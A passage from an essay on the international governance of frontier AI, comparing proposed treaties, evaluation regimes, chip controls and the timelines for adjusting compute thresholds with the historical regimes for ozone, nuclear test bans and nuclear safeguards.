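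The power to pause depends on tests that are not yet reliable. Small changes in the wording of a question can alter a model's score considerably, and Britain's AI institute has said its evaluations cannot certify that a system is safe. The researcher Luca Righetti points out that a model that fails a test of dangerous biological knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes may still be unable to help a beginner make a weapon. He suggests trials with non-experts, which would produce results that are harder to dispute. Miotti and Akash Wasil would instead make developers prove that their systems are safe. A government could then act without first proving danger, but someone would still have to decide what proof from developers is sufficient.

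### Turning company rules into law

The fourth arrangement starts with the frameworks that companies already publish. Outside evaluators find out which of the promises in them they can check, and authorities adopt the useful parts as standards, with penalties for violations.

The *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) commits its signatories to a common way of evaluating frontier models that builds on existing frameworks, to publishing non-sensitive results in a standard format, and to complying with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. The last commitment requires little in countries whose authorities have not set or recognised a standard. The first signatories, on 9 November 2026, were six governments, ten companies and four from civil society. They included Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral, but not Google,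 Meta, xAI, the Chinese developers, or the American and Chinese governments.

Anthropic's chief executive also combines voluntary steps with proposals for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) sets out principles for a law and announces that the company has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. A company that has already slowed down has a reason to want its competitors to do the same. That can produce a good law, although the company will prefer rules that fit its own practices.

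*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) describes how national rules could spread. An international body would certify countries rather than companies, following precedents in aviation, shipping and the fight against money laundering. Each country would regulate its own companies, so foreign inspectors would not need to see the companies' secrets. Members could refuse imports that rely on AI from uncertified countries and withhold specialised chips from those countries.

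This would give countries the kind of incentive that made the Montreal Protocol work. But the import rule looks hard to apply, because a port official can see whether an oil tanker has separate ballast tanks but not which model wrote the software in a washing machine. Withholding chips would be more practical.

The NIH guidelines worked well after early corrections, but AI companies stand to make far more money from loose rules than the biologists did. Aguirre thinks recent incidents show that the companies cannot regulate themselves at all. But a licensing system would still need people who understand the models well enough to decide who gets a licence.

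### What carries over from the earlier regimes

AI panels could copy the ozone technology panel's practice of putting competitors in the same working group. But while scientists outside industry could measure the ozone layer themselves, outside researchers need the developer's permission to examine an unreleased model. An AI panel therefore depends on companies for evidence of the danger as well as advice on the remedy.

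Methods for measuring AI abilities are unsettled, so evaluators could easily disagree about the same test scores, as American and Soviet seismologists disagreed about the same explosions in 1959. Joint trials, which the seismologists later adopted, would also suit AI evaluation. Evaluators cannot yet set a threshold like the IAEA's 8 kg of plutonium, because nobody has found a comparable quantity for a dangerous AI ability.

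Managed access made chemical inspections acceptable to governments with secrets to protect. A leak could do more harm with AI, because anyone who copies a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) has the model. According to Hatz, Jeffrey Ding's research on nuclear safety cooperation found that sharing the more complex technologies required close technical work and a lot of trust. Checks that reveal very little, such as the chip challenge, suit rivals better than open access to their laboratories.

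**Frontier AI has no obvious substitute.** People who bought refrigerators did not care which gas kept their food cold, but buyers of frontier AI want the same abilities that can make it dangerous. Skill at finding software flaws, for example, can help a defender or an attacker. Safer training methods might reduce the danger, but no company can yet sell a product with all the benefits and none of the risk. Access to chips could replace the missing commercial incentive, but the World Internet Conference report already describes export controls as a form of technological blockade, so China may not accept them as the basis of a cooperative regime.

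### The time problem

In 2024, Belfield wrote that only a few companies could train frontier models, and only once or twice a year. Anthropic's Fable 5 was in use by June 2026, and Fable 5.2 followed in November, the same month OpenAI released a new flagship. Six months is therefore a reasonable round figure for the time between one company's models, but the frontier advances more often than that because several companies are competing.

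| Rules | Preparation | Final talks | Whole period | One company's models in that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC controls | June 1974 to December 1986 | 9 months | 13 years 3 months | About 26 |
| Test-ban monitoring | July 1976 to early 1994 | Under 3 years | 20 years 2 months | About 40 |
| Nuclear inspection rules | 1959 to June 1970 | 9 months | About 12 years | About 24 |

If an AI treaty took as long as the CFC controls did, counting from the first company safety policy in September 2023, governments would adopt it in December 2036. If it took as long as the test ban, they would adopt it in late 2043.

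These dates are too pessimistic as forecasts, because governments did not want a complete test ban for much of the 1970s and 1980s, and the CFC period includes several years of failed bargaining. The Safeguards Committee's nine months are equally misleading, but too optimistic, because the committee began in 1970 with an aim that governments had settled two years earlier and with a decade of inspectors' experience. A committee that started now and worked as fast would finish in September 2027, just in time for the UN's review of AI governance.

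In all three cases, the final talks were short compared with the preparation. Technical preparation takes longest, so governments and experts could begin it before any treaty talks open. They could concentrate on work that would still be useful after the next model release, such as a register of chips, rules for evaluators' access and a format for reporting incidents. Trager and colleagues similarly propose that governments agree on the structure of a new body within six months of a summit and develop its standards separately.

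Numerical limits need frequent revision. Suppose, for illustration, that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year. A model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years, and would fall below a threshold fixed at today's level. Miotti and Wasil suggest that governments review their threshold every year, but it would be three times too high by each review. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler would revise thresholds as often as every couple of months, which would keep the error to about 20%. No treaty conference could work that fast, so governments would have to let a technical body change the number within limits they had agreed in advance.

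The alternative is to slow the technology down. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. Anthropic's six-week delay is slightly shorter than the 1958 Geneva Conference of Experts.
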